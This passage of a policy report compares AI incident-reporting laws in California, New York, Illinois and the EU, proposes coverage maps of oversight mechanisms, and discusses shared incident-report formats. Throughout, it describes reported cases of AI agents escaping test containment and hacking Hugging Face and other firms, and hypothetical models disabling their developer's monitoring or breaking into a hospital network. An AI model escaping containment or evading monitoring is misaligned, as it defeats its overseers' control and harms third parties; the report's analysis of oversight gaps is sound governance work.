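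A model can also cross the threshold through later training. If Anthropic gave the example model another 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, its total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and it would become a frontier model. Someone therefore has to keep a running count for each model. The laws are less clear about a model partway through its first training run. California counts the company as a frontier developer once it starts a run it intends to take past the threshold, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute. Under a literal reading of that definition, an incident halfway through the run might not involve a frontier model.

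### What makes an incident reportable

The three states share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The first part covers death or injury from the theft, alteration or unauthorised use of model weights, and the second covers death or injury from loss of control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For this part, the model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The fourth covers certain kinds of deception. The EU defines a serious incident mainly by the harm, and gives much less weight to how the AI caused it.

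| Event | Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Serious incident (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| A person dies or suffers injury | Counts if it results from loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights. Otherwise it must be part of a catastrophe | Counts if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health |
| Property damage | Must exceed $1 billion, excluding falls in share value, and arise in one of the specified ways | Counts if serious, with no fixed sum. Serious environmental harm also counts |
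| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Counts only if it meets another part of the definition | Counts if serious and irreversible |
| Breach of fundamental rights | Does not count | Counts if it infringes EU obligations that protect those rights |
| Theft of model weights | Counts only if it results in death or injury | Counts only if one of the listed harms follows |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Counts without any injury if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit such deception | No separate category |
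| Near miss | Only the deception clause could cover one | Does not count |
| Event during testing | May count, apart from the exception for tests of deception | Disputed if the model is not yet on the market |

If a general-purpose model inside a hospital's software recommended the wrong doses and killed 60 patients, the EU definition would cover the deaths. The state definition probably would not, even though more than 50 people died, because the model would not have helped make a weapon, committed the equivalent of a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. Other laws on medical products and negligence might apply, but the offices that receive frontier AI incident reports might never hear about the case.

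A model that disabled its developer's monitoring and hid the fact might have to be reported in California before it had hurt anyone. The EU definition has no equivalent clause, although the EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers some cybersecurity breaches that the definition leaves out.

California's legislature deliberately excluded most near misses from its law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm. This reduces the number of reports and makes it easier to tell whether an event qualifies. It also means the state can learn about a stolen model only after someone has used it to injure people, when the most useful time to warn other developers has passed. The whistleblower chapter is less strict and also covers a theft of model weights that causes property damage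 or loss, so an employee could have grounds to disclose a theft that the company does not have to report.

The exception for testing applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, such as an exercise in which researchers give a model a reason to disable its monitoring and watch whether it does. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary test of hacking ability, the exception would not obviously apply. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the laws give no measure for that.

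### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had lobbied against the law the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes by their own models.

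OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as behaviour that "could bypass" another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

The word "could" would bring in some near misses, which substantially improves on the present definition. But the proposal concentrates on harm to third parties, so it might not cover a model that broke into only its own developer's systems, which is as far as OpenAI's models had got before they reached Hugging Face. The amendment would also still apply only to frontier models, so it would not help with models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A duty to monitor is useful to the state only if the developer must also report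 what it finds.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that OpenAI's request for more regulation could help it keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI has said its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller company might struggle to absorb similar costs. This is a good reason to examine the cybersecurity requirements carefully, but a weaker objection to reporting, which costs little unless a company has many incidents.

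The gap was still a concern in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) said California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Department of Technology's yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, is unlikely to deal with the gap because it covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "critical safety incident". The legislature would have to take up the matter separately. New York is more flexible because its office can consider additional reporting requirements when it writes regulations.

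### Compute, capability, designation or the company

Legislators favour compute because developers can estimate it before training begins. The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Forum user Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that one series of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the state threshold. After Anthropic's disclosure, he thought several of them were probably below it.

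States could lower their threshold to 10²⁵, which would match the EU's and cover the example model. This would add paperwork for models well behind the frontier, and legislators would probably have to lower the figure again as training became more efficient. Developers can stay under a compute threshold by improving their methods, even if they aren't trying to avoid the law. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the state definitions do not expressly count the compute used to train the larger model. The EU has partly addressed this problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose models if the larger one did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

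Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data on three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because reinforcement learning had improved them. A rule tied to pretraining would have missed that progress. Kaplan also warns that limits on pretraining alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

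A capability trigger is hard to apply because someone must test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. If the developer runs the tests, it can choose easy ones or make little effort to bring out the model's full ability. Results also depend on the tools and instructions that testers give the model, so two honest evaluators may disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. A capability trigger therefore needs a specified test and an evaluator whom the developer does not control.

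The EU combines compute and capability with a third approach, official designation. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the provider can argue that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

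Designation is the best of these tools for an unusual model that no numerical rule anticipated, but it requires expert staff and time, and developers cannot always predict the outcome. A developer could delay designation by revealing little about a model or keeping it unreleased. After designation, the Act allows a provider to request reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, according to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. Outsiders can follow the results through the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date.

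A fourth option is to regulate the company and apply its duties to all its models. A company with weak security does not become safer because its next model needs less compute. However, harmless models would come under the same rules as dangerous ones unless the law distinguished between them. The company's size is also an imperfect guide to risk. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no product would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, and a fast-growing company would not meet it until the year after its revenue passed that level. A company might also try to move risky work into a separate business. To address this, the state laws add together the revenues of affiliates under common control, but a partner that the company funds without controlling would not count as an affiliate.

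The state laws use a company's revenue to decide whether it has the fuller duties, then apply most of those duties only to models above the compute threshold. This is reasonable for safety frameworks and audits, which take a lot of work, but less so for incident reports. Legislators could require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving any of their foundation models. California's whistleblower chapter is already written on the assumption that such incidents can occur. This would probably add few reports, because the definition covers only very severe harm. It would not cover a company that had never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. To cover that company, a state would need a lower threshold or a power of designation like the Commission's.

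### When another firm modifies the model

All these rules are harder to apply when one firm builds on another's model. Suppose Company A trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its weights. Company B then fine-tunes it with 10²³ operations, one two-thousandth as many, and this removes the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, hundreds of times more than Company B used. Company B would therefore probably not take on a model provider's duties, though it could have other duties if it built a high-risk system. The rule spares thousands of small firms from regulation over minor adjustments. But removing safeguards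 takes very little compute, so the amount of compute used is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is.

The American laws leave more room for argument. California and New York refer to the compute that "the person has used" to train the model, which suggests that Company B is not a frontier developer because Company A did nearly all the training. Illinois's definition omits those words, so it would be easier to argue there that Company B had trained a frontier model, as the count includes both the original run and later fine-tuning. Even on that reading, Company B would need more than $500 million in revenue before it had to publish a framework.

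Company A is still a frontier developer, but it must report only incidents involving "its" frontier models, and the laws do not specify whether a version altered by another firm still counts as one of them. Company A might not learn of an incident anyway, because anyone can run published weights on their own computers. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Each company could therefore hold the other responsible, and the incident might go unreported.

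The position is clearer when Company B only sends requests to a model that Company A runs, because Company A clearly still has a frontier model of its own and can observe at least some of the use. It can also require Company B by contract to tell it about serious incidents. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, but a buyer that has never trained such a model does not obviously meet either state's definition of a frontier developer. Legislators could resolve this by transferring the duties with the model. For modified models, they could require the firm that changed the safeguards to report incidents directly to the state, however little compute it used.

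## Mapping what each mechanism covers and finding the gaps

A coverage map is a table with harmful situations down one side and oversight mechanisms across the top. It puts the triggers of separate rules side by side, so a situation that meets none of them is easy to see. Accountants already make similar tables for companies. *10 steps to prepare your assurance map*, from ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, describes one method, and HM Treasury has issued guidance with an example for British government departments.

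In ICAEW's method, the mapper agrees how much assurance each part of the organisation needs before assessing how much it gets. Comparing the two shows where there is too little assurance or too much. Without an agreed amount, nobody can tell whether an empty cell in the map is a serious gap or a sensible decision to leave a trivial risk alone.

### How to build the map

For AI oversight, the work can go in this order:

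1. Fix the date and the places that the map covers. A map of Illinois in 2027 would have no audits in it, and a map for 2028 would.
2. List the situations. Each one should name a model, a stage and a harm, such as "an unreleased model breaks into another company's network during a test". A label like "cybersecurity" is too broad, because a rule may cover released models and miss unreleased ones. Past incidents are a good source of rows, and so are known weaknesses in the law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no way of adding together related incidents when each falls below the threshold. A series of small incidents therefore deserves its own row.
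3. Decide how much checking each situation needs, considering how severe and how complex it is and what has gone wrong before.
4. List the mechanisms by provision. SB 53 needs separate columns for incident reports, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection, because each has its own trigger.
5. Mark every cell as covered, partly covered, not covered or unclear.
6. Wherever a mechanism would produce a finding, write down who receives it and what the recipient must do.
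7. Show the map to the people who run the mechanisms, and correct it. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide from the office that audits US federal programmes for Congress, tells analysts to confirm their findings with the agencies concerned at each of the first three stages of a review.

Of the four marks, "covered" means a legal rule applies to the whole situation. "Partly covered" means the rule applies to some of it, or a company does the checking voluntarily and could stop. "Not covered" means someone has read the relevant rules and found none that applies. "Unclear" means the rules can be read in more than one way, or nobody has finished reading them.

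The last two are easy to confuse, since both leave the mapper with nothing to cite. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every type of source for a jurisdiction and an outside expert had seen the results without pointing to anything more. Otherwise they wrote "coverage uncertain".

### A worked example

The example below is an illustration. Its rules are invented and simpler than any real law, though each resembles a mechanism already described.

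- Incident reports: A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold must report any serious injury that such a model causes. A state office must investigate and can order the company to fix the fault.
- Yearly audit: An auditor checks the safeguards on the same company's released models above the threshold and the security of its unreleased ones. The attorney general receives the report and may act on it.
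- Outside testing: Developers invite evaluators to test each model before release. No law requires the tests, and only the developer sees the results.
- Product assessment: An assessor checks recruitment software before it goes on sale, and a regulator must block products that fail.
- Whistleblower channel: Safety staff at a company with a model above the threshold may disclose a severe danger from its models to the attorney general, who may act.

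| Situation | Incident report | Audit | Outside testing | Product assessment | Whistleblower channel | Must anyone outside the company act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model above the threshold: it helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, and patients suffer serious injuries | Covered | Covered | Partly | Not covered | Covered | Yes, the state office |
| Internal-only model above the threshold: it disables its developer's monitoring, without injuring anyone | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | No |
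| Released model below the threshold, from a company that has never exceeded it: it causes the same injuries as the first model | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Downstream product: a recruitment tool built on a released model rejects older applicants | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Yes, the product regulator |
| Open-weight model above the threshold: another firm removes its safeguards, and a criminal uses the altered version to attack a hospital, injuring patients | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Not covered | Not covered | No, unless the incident rule applies |
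| Several agents: ordering agents from three companies react to one another and use up a wholesaler's stock of a medicine, though each works as designed and nobody suffers an injury | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No, because there is no finding |

The row for several agents is empty. Only the released model has more than one mechanism marked "covered". For the internal-only model, the model below the threshold and the open-weight model, someone could produce a useful finding, but nobody outside the company would clearly have to act on it. The downstream product has a single mechanism, and the product's regulator must respond to a finding.

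Even if every mechanism works as intended, someone is therefore required to act in only two of the six situations. Adding a sixth mechanism for released models would not change that number. Requiring the attorney general to respond to whistleblowers would raise it to three without any new checks, and settling whether an altered model still counts as the original developer's could raise it to four. Covering the model below the threshold would require a wider trigger, and covering the agents would require a mechanism that applies to more than one company at a time.

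The answer also depends on how strictly the mapper defines "act". California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports but cannot order a repair. If acting means making sure someone fixes the fault, a map of California would have a "no" even in the first row.

### The stack, the thematic map, and anchors and hooks

The first step in mapping is to find out which instruments exist, a large task in a field with more than a thousand standards. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, describes three tools that can help. They come from *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft that the nonprofit Partnership on AI published jointly with Microsoft.

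The first tool, the governance stack, sorts instruments by how abstract they are, with declarations by groups of countries at the top, legislation in the middle, and detailed industry standards at the bottom. According to Tanner and colleagues, the stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. This growth reflects new kinds of instrument and is a poor measure of how many risks they cover together.

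The thematic map has the layers of the stack on its vertical axis and themes such as transparency, safety and accountability on its horizontal axis. Partnership on AI took the themes from the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST. Plotting instruments on this grid might show, for example, that a theme has plenty of legislation but few technical standards to help companies follow it.

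"Anchors" and "hooks" describe how instruments on the map are linked. An anchor is a foundation for other efforts, and a hook extends an anchor to another theme or layer. For example, companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks through the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The framework can be an anchor for other instruments on risk management, and a hook when someone connects it to the AI Act's transparency requirements.

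These tools help compile the columns of a coverage map, but they cannot replace its rows. The "safety" column of the thematic map could contain a declaration, several laws and a dozen standards that all leave out models a company uses only internally. Hooks have a similar limit because they connect only texts. The AI Act could refer to the same risk categories as a voluntary framework without anyone having to pass findings from one to the other.

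Brookings and its partners discussed the draft with officials and other specialists in April 2026. Some participants warned of "anchor inflation", in which people call so many instruments foundational that the word no longer helps to organise them. They also asked for a view by sector and for regularly updated maps, since the rules can change within a week. Another concern was that a layer may not do in practice what it was intended to do. A government safety institute, for instance, might begin by looking out for future risks and later move towards enforcement.

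### What a map of documents cannot show

Two large mapping studies from 2026 show how much can be learned from documents alone. Schwab and colleagues searched 20 jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision on each subject, but only five have more than one on each, and only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, so the hand-off gap in the illustration occurs in many real cases.

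The choice of categories affects such results. Schwab and colleagues count a reporting duty only if it applies after serious harm. A country that required companies to report only near misses would therefore be counted as having no incident reporting.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 US federal documents on AI and records which of 24 risks and 14 economic sectors each one mentions. A document received a "good" score on a risk only if it described clear measures, typically in a paragraph or more. The scores came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model that had done best in a comparison with human reviewers on six documents.

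They then compared the documents with 272 experts' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. For every pair of sector and risk, they calculated:

divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

Experts rated finance 5 out of 5, or extremely vulnerable, for fraud and manipulation, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. A rating of 5 counts as 1, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. To get one score per sector, Hung and colleagues squared the divergences for all 24 risks, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large mismatches extra weight. Finance had the highest score.

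This does not prove that American finance lacks protection from AI fraud, because the dataset leaves out most general laws, many of which apply to finance. The dataset also includes proposals, so a bill that Congress never passed counts as much as a statute. Hung and colleagues therefore present the scores as a ranking of areas to examine more closely. They caution that a high score does not establish poor oversight, and that extensive coverage in documents does not guarantee effective oversight.

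In the Hugging Face breach, practice fell short of what the documents suggested in one respect and went beyond what they clearly required in another. Someone mapping coverage from OpenAI's procedures might have marked early detection as covered, but staff let the test continue after the first alert. OpenAI also briefed the Commission, even though the map would have had to mark the EU's reporting duty as "unclear".

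A mapper can narrow this gap by adding to each column when someone last used the mechanism and what happened to the finding. Illinois's audit column would have neither until auditors complete their first reports. Interviews with the people who receive findings would also help, because a mailbox for findings looks the same on paper whether or not anyone reads it.

### Testing models and testing whole systems

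Even a mechanism in regular use may examine the wrong thing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on AI audits that consider how the parts of a system work together. It begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An update to the aircraft's control software had been introduced without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter the resulting errors. Testing each component separately might not have revealed the danger, which came from how software, aircraft and crew worked together.

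Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection. This gave them 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates. They kept the 58 that treated the connections within or between systems as central to an audit, and identified three kinds of place where those connections occur.

| Where parts meet | What an auditor might examine | Who is usually involved |
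|---|---|---|
| Between components of one AI system | Whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output | Developers |
| Between an AI system and its surroundings | How doctors use a diagnostic system's recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first | Specialists in the field and users |
| Between two or more AI systems | How a commercial language model's summaries of patient records affect a second system that predicts clinical risk | Managers and policymakers |

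Of the 58 documents, 65.5% propose or conceptualise a method rather than apply an existing one. Fewer than 30% deal with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Technical performance is the most common subject, at 69.0%, while 10.3% assess whether connected parts are compatible and 6.9% assess whether someone has clear authority over decisions where the parts meet. Some documents treat a test of the model as a test of the system. One claimed to audit systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but used only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity.

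The audits were weakest on connections between separate AI systems. Researchers usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. These cases involved a general-purpose model built into a particular application. The agents in the illustration are even further from what the audits examined, because they belong to different companies and meet only in a market. Federal policy has a similar gap. Hung and colleagues found that only nine of their 684 documents mention risks from several agents interacting, and only one covers them in any detail.

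Davis and colleagues compare the 58 documents with aerospace audits, which require an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault. Most of the AI audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. The reviewers conclude that such work is closer to evaluation than to formal auditing. This fairly describes the research literature, but it does not show how many companies test whole systems without publishing the results.

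The review team acknowledges that its search had limits. AI auditors seldom use the term "system integration", so the team searched broadly and then selected documents by hand. Academic databases may under-represent work by industry and community groups, and many of the documents refer to Western laws and principles. The team also excluded technical standards from two major standards bodies and anything not in English. The search ended before Illinois passed its audit law, so the review does not cover that law or anything later.

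To show how heavily the field concentrates on models, Davis and colleagues cite a study in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. That study is *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which Davis and Moon also worked on. It found that 453 of 791 measures target the model, which is 57.3%. Its main text gives no overall total for measures of the full system, but its other numbers support the 3% figure. Such measures make up 10.7% of the 205 linked to harms to society at large, and the study mentions none under other types of harm. That makes about 22 measures, or 2.8% of the 791.

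Fifteen of those 22 concern sustainability, such as a system's total energy use. The other seven or so, less than 1% of all the measures, assess a full system for something else. Of all the measures, 42.6% target outputs and 25.4% target how users interact with them. The percentages for different components overlap because one measure can target several.

Researchers proposed these measures in papers, and companies or regulators may use a different mix. The papers date from 2011 to 2023, according to *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025), and the analysis focused on systems built for particular applications. The percentages therefore cannot show how much full-system testing frontier developers do in 2026. For a coverage map, it matters more that Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement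 of one component to a harm that users later experienced. A good score for a model is thus weak evidence about the products built on it. Each cell in the map should state what the test examined, and a mapper should not copy a "covered" mark from the model's row to the product's.

### Mistakes in drawing and reading the map

A map that counts laws and standards, which are easy to list, can overstate how many situations they cover. The incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois share a definition, so giving each state its own column would make the map look three times as full, even though the marks in those columns would be almost identical.

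Another mistake is to treat voluntary commitments as duties. A developer that invites outside testers this year can decline to do so next year, or limit what they examine. But a promise labeled voluntary can become enforceable under SB 53 once a large developer puts it in its safety framework. The mapper should ask what would happen if the company broke the commitment, and who could do something about it.

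People looking for savings may also mistake useful overlap for waste. GAO distinguishes three conditions that can be confused. Fragmentation means more than one agency works in the same broad area and the service could be improved. Overlap means agencies or programmes have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means they do the same things for the same people. In its guide, GAO accepts that involving several agencies may be appropriate or beneficial when a problem is large or complex, and it asks analysts to look for good effects as well as bad ones before recommending changes.

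In AI oversight, the value of a second check depends largely on whether it uses different evidence from the first. In the illustration, the audit and the incident report both cover the released model, but the auditor examines its safeguards and the report follows an injury, so either could reveal something the other missed. Two auditors who read the same company documents and interview the same managers would add much less to each other's work.

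Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in the Brookings discussion argued that reconciling overlapping requirements burdens smaller organisations and public bodies most. If two mechanisms need the same facts, letting the company submit them once would remove much of that work while keeping both checks.

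## Making incident reports and model documentation exchangeable

A company will have to submit the same facts more than once unless every organization that needs them can use the same record. For example, if a developer's next auditor wants to use a state office's report about a model that broke into a hospital's network, the office and the auditor need shared definitions, a shared format, a common identifier, a version history and rules on confidentiality.

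Without shared definitions, the auditor may draw the wrong conclusion from the office's files. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of an "AI incident", which covers harm to people, property, communities or the environment and sets no minimum level of harm. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower. The Hugging Face breach appears as an incident in the OECD's database but led to no mandatory report in California, so an auditor who searched only the state's files could conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

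A shared format determines whether incident reports contain the facts their readers need. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI* and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a fault, they need the model's name and version, and how and where the user accessed it. Most forms ask only for the name or leave the other details to free text. A report that "Claude" misbehaved could refer to many versions, used on a website or inside another company's product.

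Without a common identifier, the auditor can't tell whether a news story, a whistleblower's disclosure and the state's report concern one break-in or three. A version history matters because early reports are often wrong. If one report lists two injured patients and a later one lists three, a reader who doesn't know that the second replaces the first may count five.

Confidentiality rules determine what the office that receives incident reports may pass on. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public might not have access to companies' incident reports in California. An official who is unsure whether an auditor may see a report has good reason to withhold it. Rules on who may see each field of a report would help. Longpre and colleagues, for example, would give incident databases only the public information in a report and give developers the full technical details.

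### Eleven entries that mention one breach

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database compiled automatically from news reports, shows what happens without a dependable identifier. At least 11 of its entries mention the Hugging Face breach. Seven are mainly about that breach:

- *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, dated 20 July 2026, names no developer.
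- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* names OpenAI and describes the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure.
- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, dated 25 July, places the attack on 11 to 13 July.
- *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, dated 26 July, places it on 22 July.
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, dated 28 July, adds four other platforms and lists harm to human or fundamental rights.
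- *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, also dated 28 July, adds a customer of a second technology company.
- *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, dated 6 August, retells the breach after OpenAI disclosed how the agents had worked together.

These seven reports describe the same event, but deleting six of them would lose information because several add facts that emerged later. They also contradict each other. The date of 22 July must be wrong, since OpenAI had publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

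The other four entries overlap with the breach but do not duplicate it. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* covers a wider set of escapes, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* is mostly about the wiki. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* combines events at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The summary of *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* reports a breach, but the entry's explanation classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred.

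OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* suggests why this happened. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be listed as a separate event. Software compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model is used to determine whether they belong together. News about Hugging Face continued for weeks, adding companies and details, so the later summaries may no longer have resembled the first.

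The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, records the breach under a single incident number. *Incident 1604* gathers 12 reports, from Hugging Face's first disclosure to later newspaper investigations. A named editor maintains the entry and adds dated notes, one of which explains that the incident date of 11 July was inferred from Hugging Face's account. This takes human work, but it lets readers follow the history of the event in one place.

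A regulator counting the OECD's entries could mistake one breach for seven. If the entries carried the number 1604, or an OECD number that other databases also used, the regulator could group them in seconds. The entry that combines three companies would need a number for each event it describes.

Events should also be numbered separately from reports. The sample record in *FLARE-AI* has a unique identifier, but it belongs to the report, so two researchers who reported the same flaw would produce two identifiers. In software security, many organisations can issue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers, each within its own area, and the nonprofit MITRE handles disputes. AI incident offices could divide the work of numbering in the same way, without giving one office control over all the records.

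### Deadlines and contents in California, New York and the EU

Legal reporting duties add another difficulty, because the same event can require several reports on different days. Under the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must report any serious incident "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. For this duty, the voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines that depend on the harm.

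| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer may amend its report |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Depends on the office's rules and requests |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | An update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

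When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A California State Assembly analysis describes the state's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the law counts from the incident's discovery. In the Hugging Face breach, discovery came about a week after the intrusion ended.

### One invented event and its reports

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a released model, working as an agent for a software firm, gets around its controls, breaks into the network of a hospital in Lyon and changes the settings on several infusion pumps. Two patients suffer serious injuries but survive, and the hospital restores its systems the same day.

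The developer trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earns more than $500 million a year, offers the model in New York and has signed the Code of Practice. At 10:00 on Wednesday 3 March it learns that its model was responsible and that patients were hurt. For simplicity, every reporting period starts at that moment.

- 4 March, 10:00: The developer must have warned an appropriate authority if patients are still in imminent danger.
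- 6 March, 10:00: New York's report is due, and so is one in Illinois, which has the same 72-hour limit.
- 8 March: The first report to the EU's AI Office is due. The injuries alone would allow 15 days, but the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, which allows only five.
- 18 March: California's report is due.
- 5 April: An update to the AI Office is due if the developer filed on 8 March and the incident is still open.
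- 19 June: The final EU report is due if the developer resolves the incident on 20 April.

New York's law follows California's template closely, so the developer can reuse most of its text in both states. The EU report needs much more work.

| Information | State reports | EU Code of Practice | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or the best estimates | The date, with an end date added |
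| Why it is reportable | How it meets the definition of a critical safety incident | The harm and who suffered it | Little, because the definitions differ |
| What happened | A short, plain description | The chain of events | The description, as an opening summary |
| Internal use of the model | California asks whether it was involved | No separate item | Nothing |
| Which model, and the evidence of its role | No separate item | Required | Nothing |
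| The response, and what authorities should do | No separate item | Required | Nothing |
| Root cause and related near misses | No separate item | Required as the investigation proceeds | Nothing |

Suppose the hospital discovers a third injured patient on 10 March. The reports in New York and Brussels list two injuries, and California's lists three. The developer will correct the EU record in its next update, but New York's will stay out of date unless the developer amends it or someone compares the files. Anyone comparing them could tell that they concern the same event only from the date and the description.

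A better arrangement would be a common core report that every office accepts. It would contain an event number, the version of the report, the dates of the event and its discovery, the exact model, the known harm and a description. Each law could add a supplement with further questions, such as whether the event meets California's definition. The developer would update the core once and send the new version to every office. Deadlines could still differ, because the developer could leave unknown fields blank in a report due within 72 hours and fill them in later.

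### Shared schemes for reporting incidents and flaws

The OECD has designed something close to a common core. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. They selected ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled important gaps. The 29 criteria include the affected industry, the harm and the system's level of autonomy. Many have fixed options, so that reports from different countries are easier to compare.

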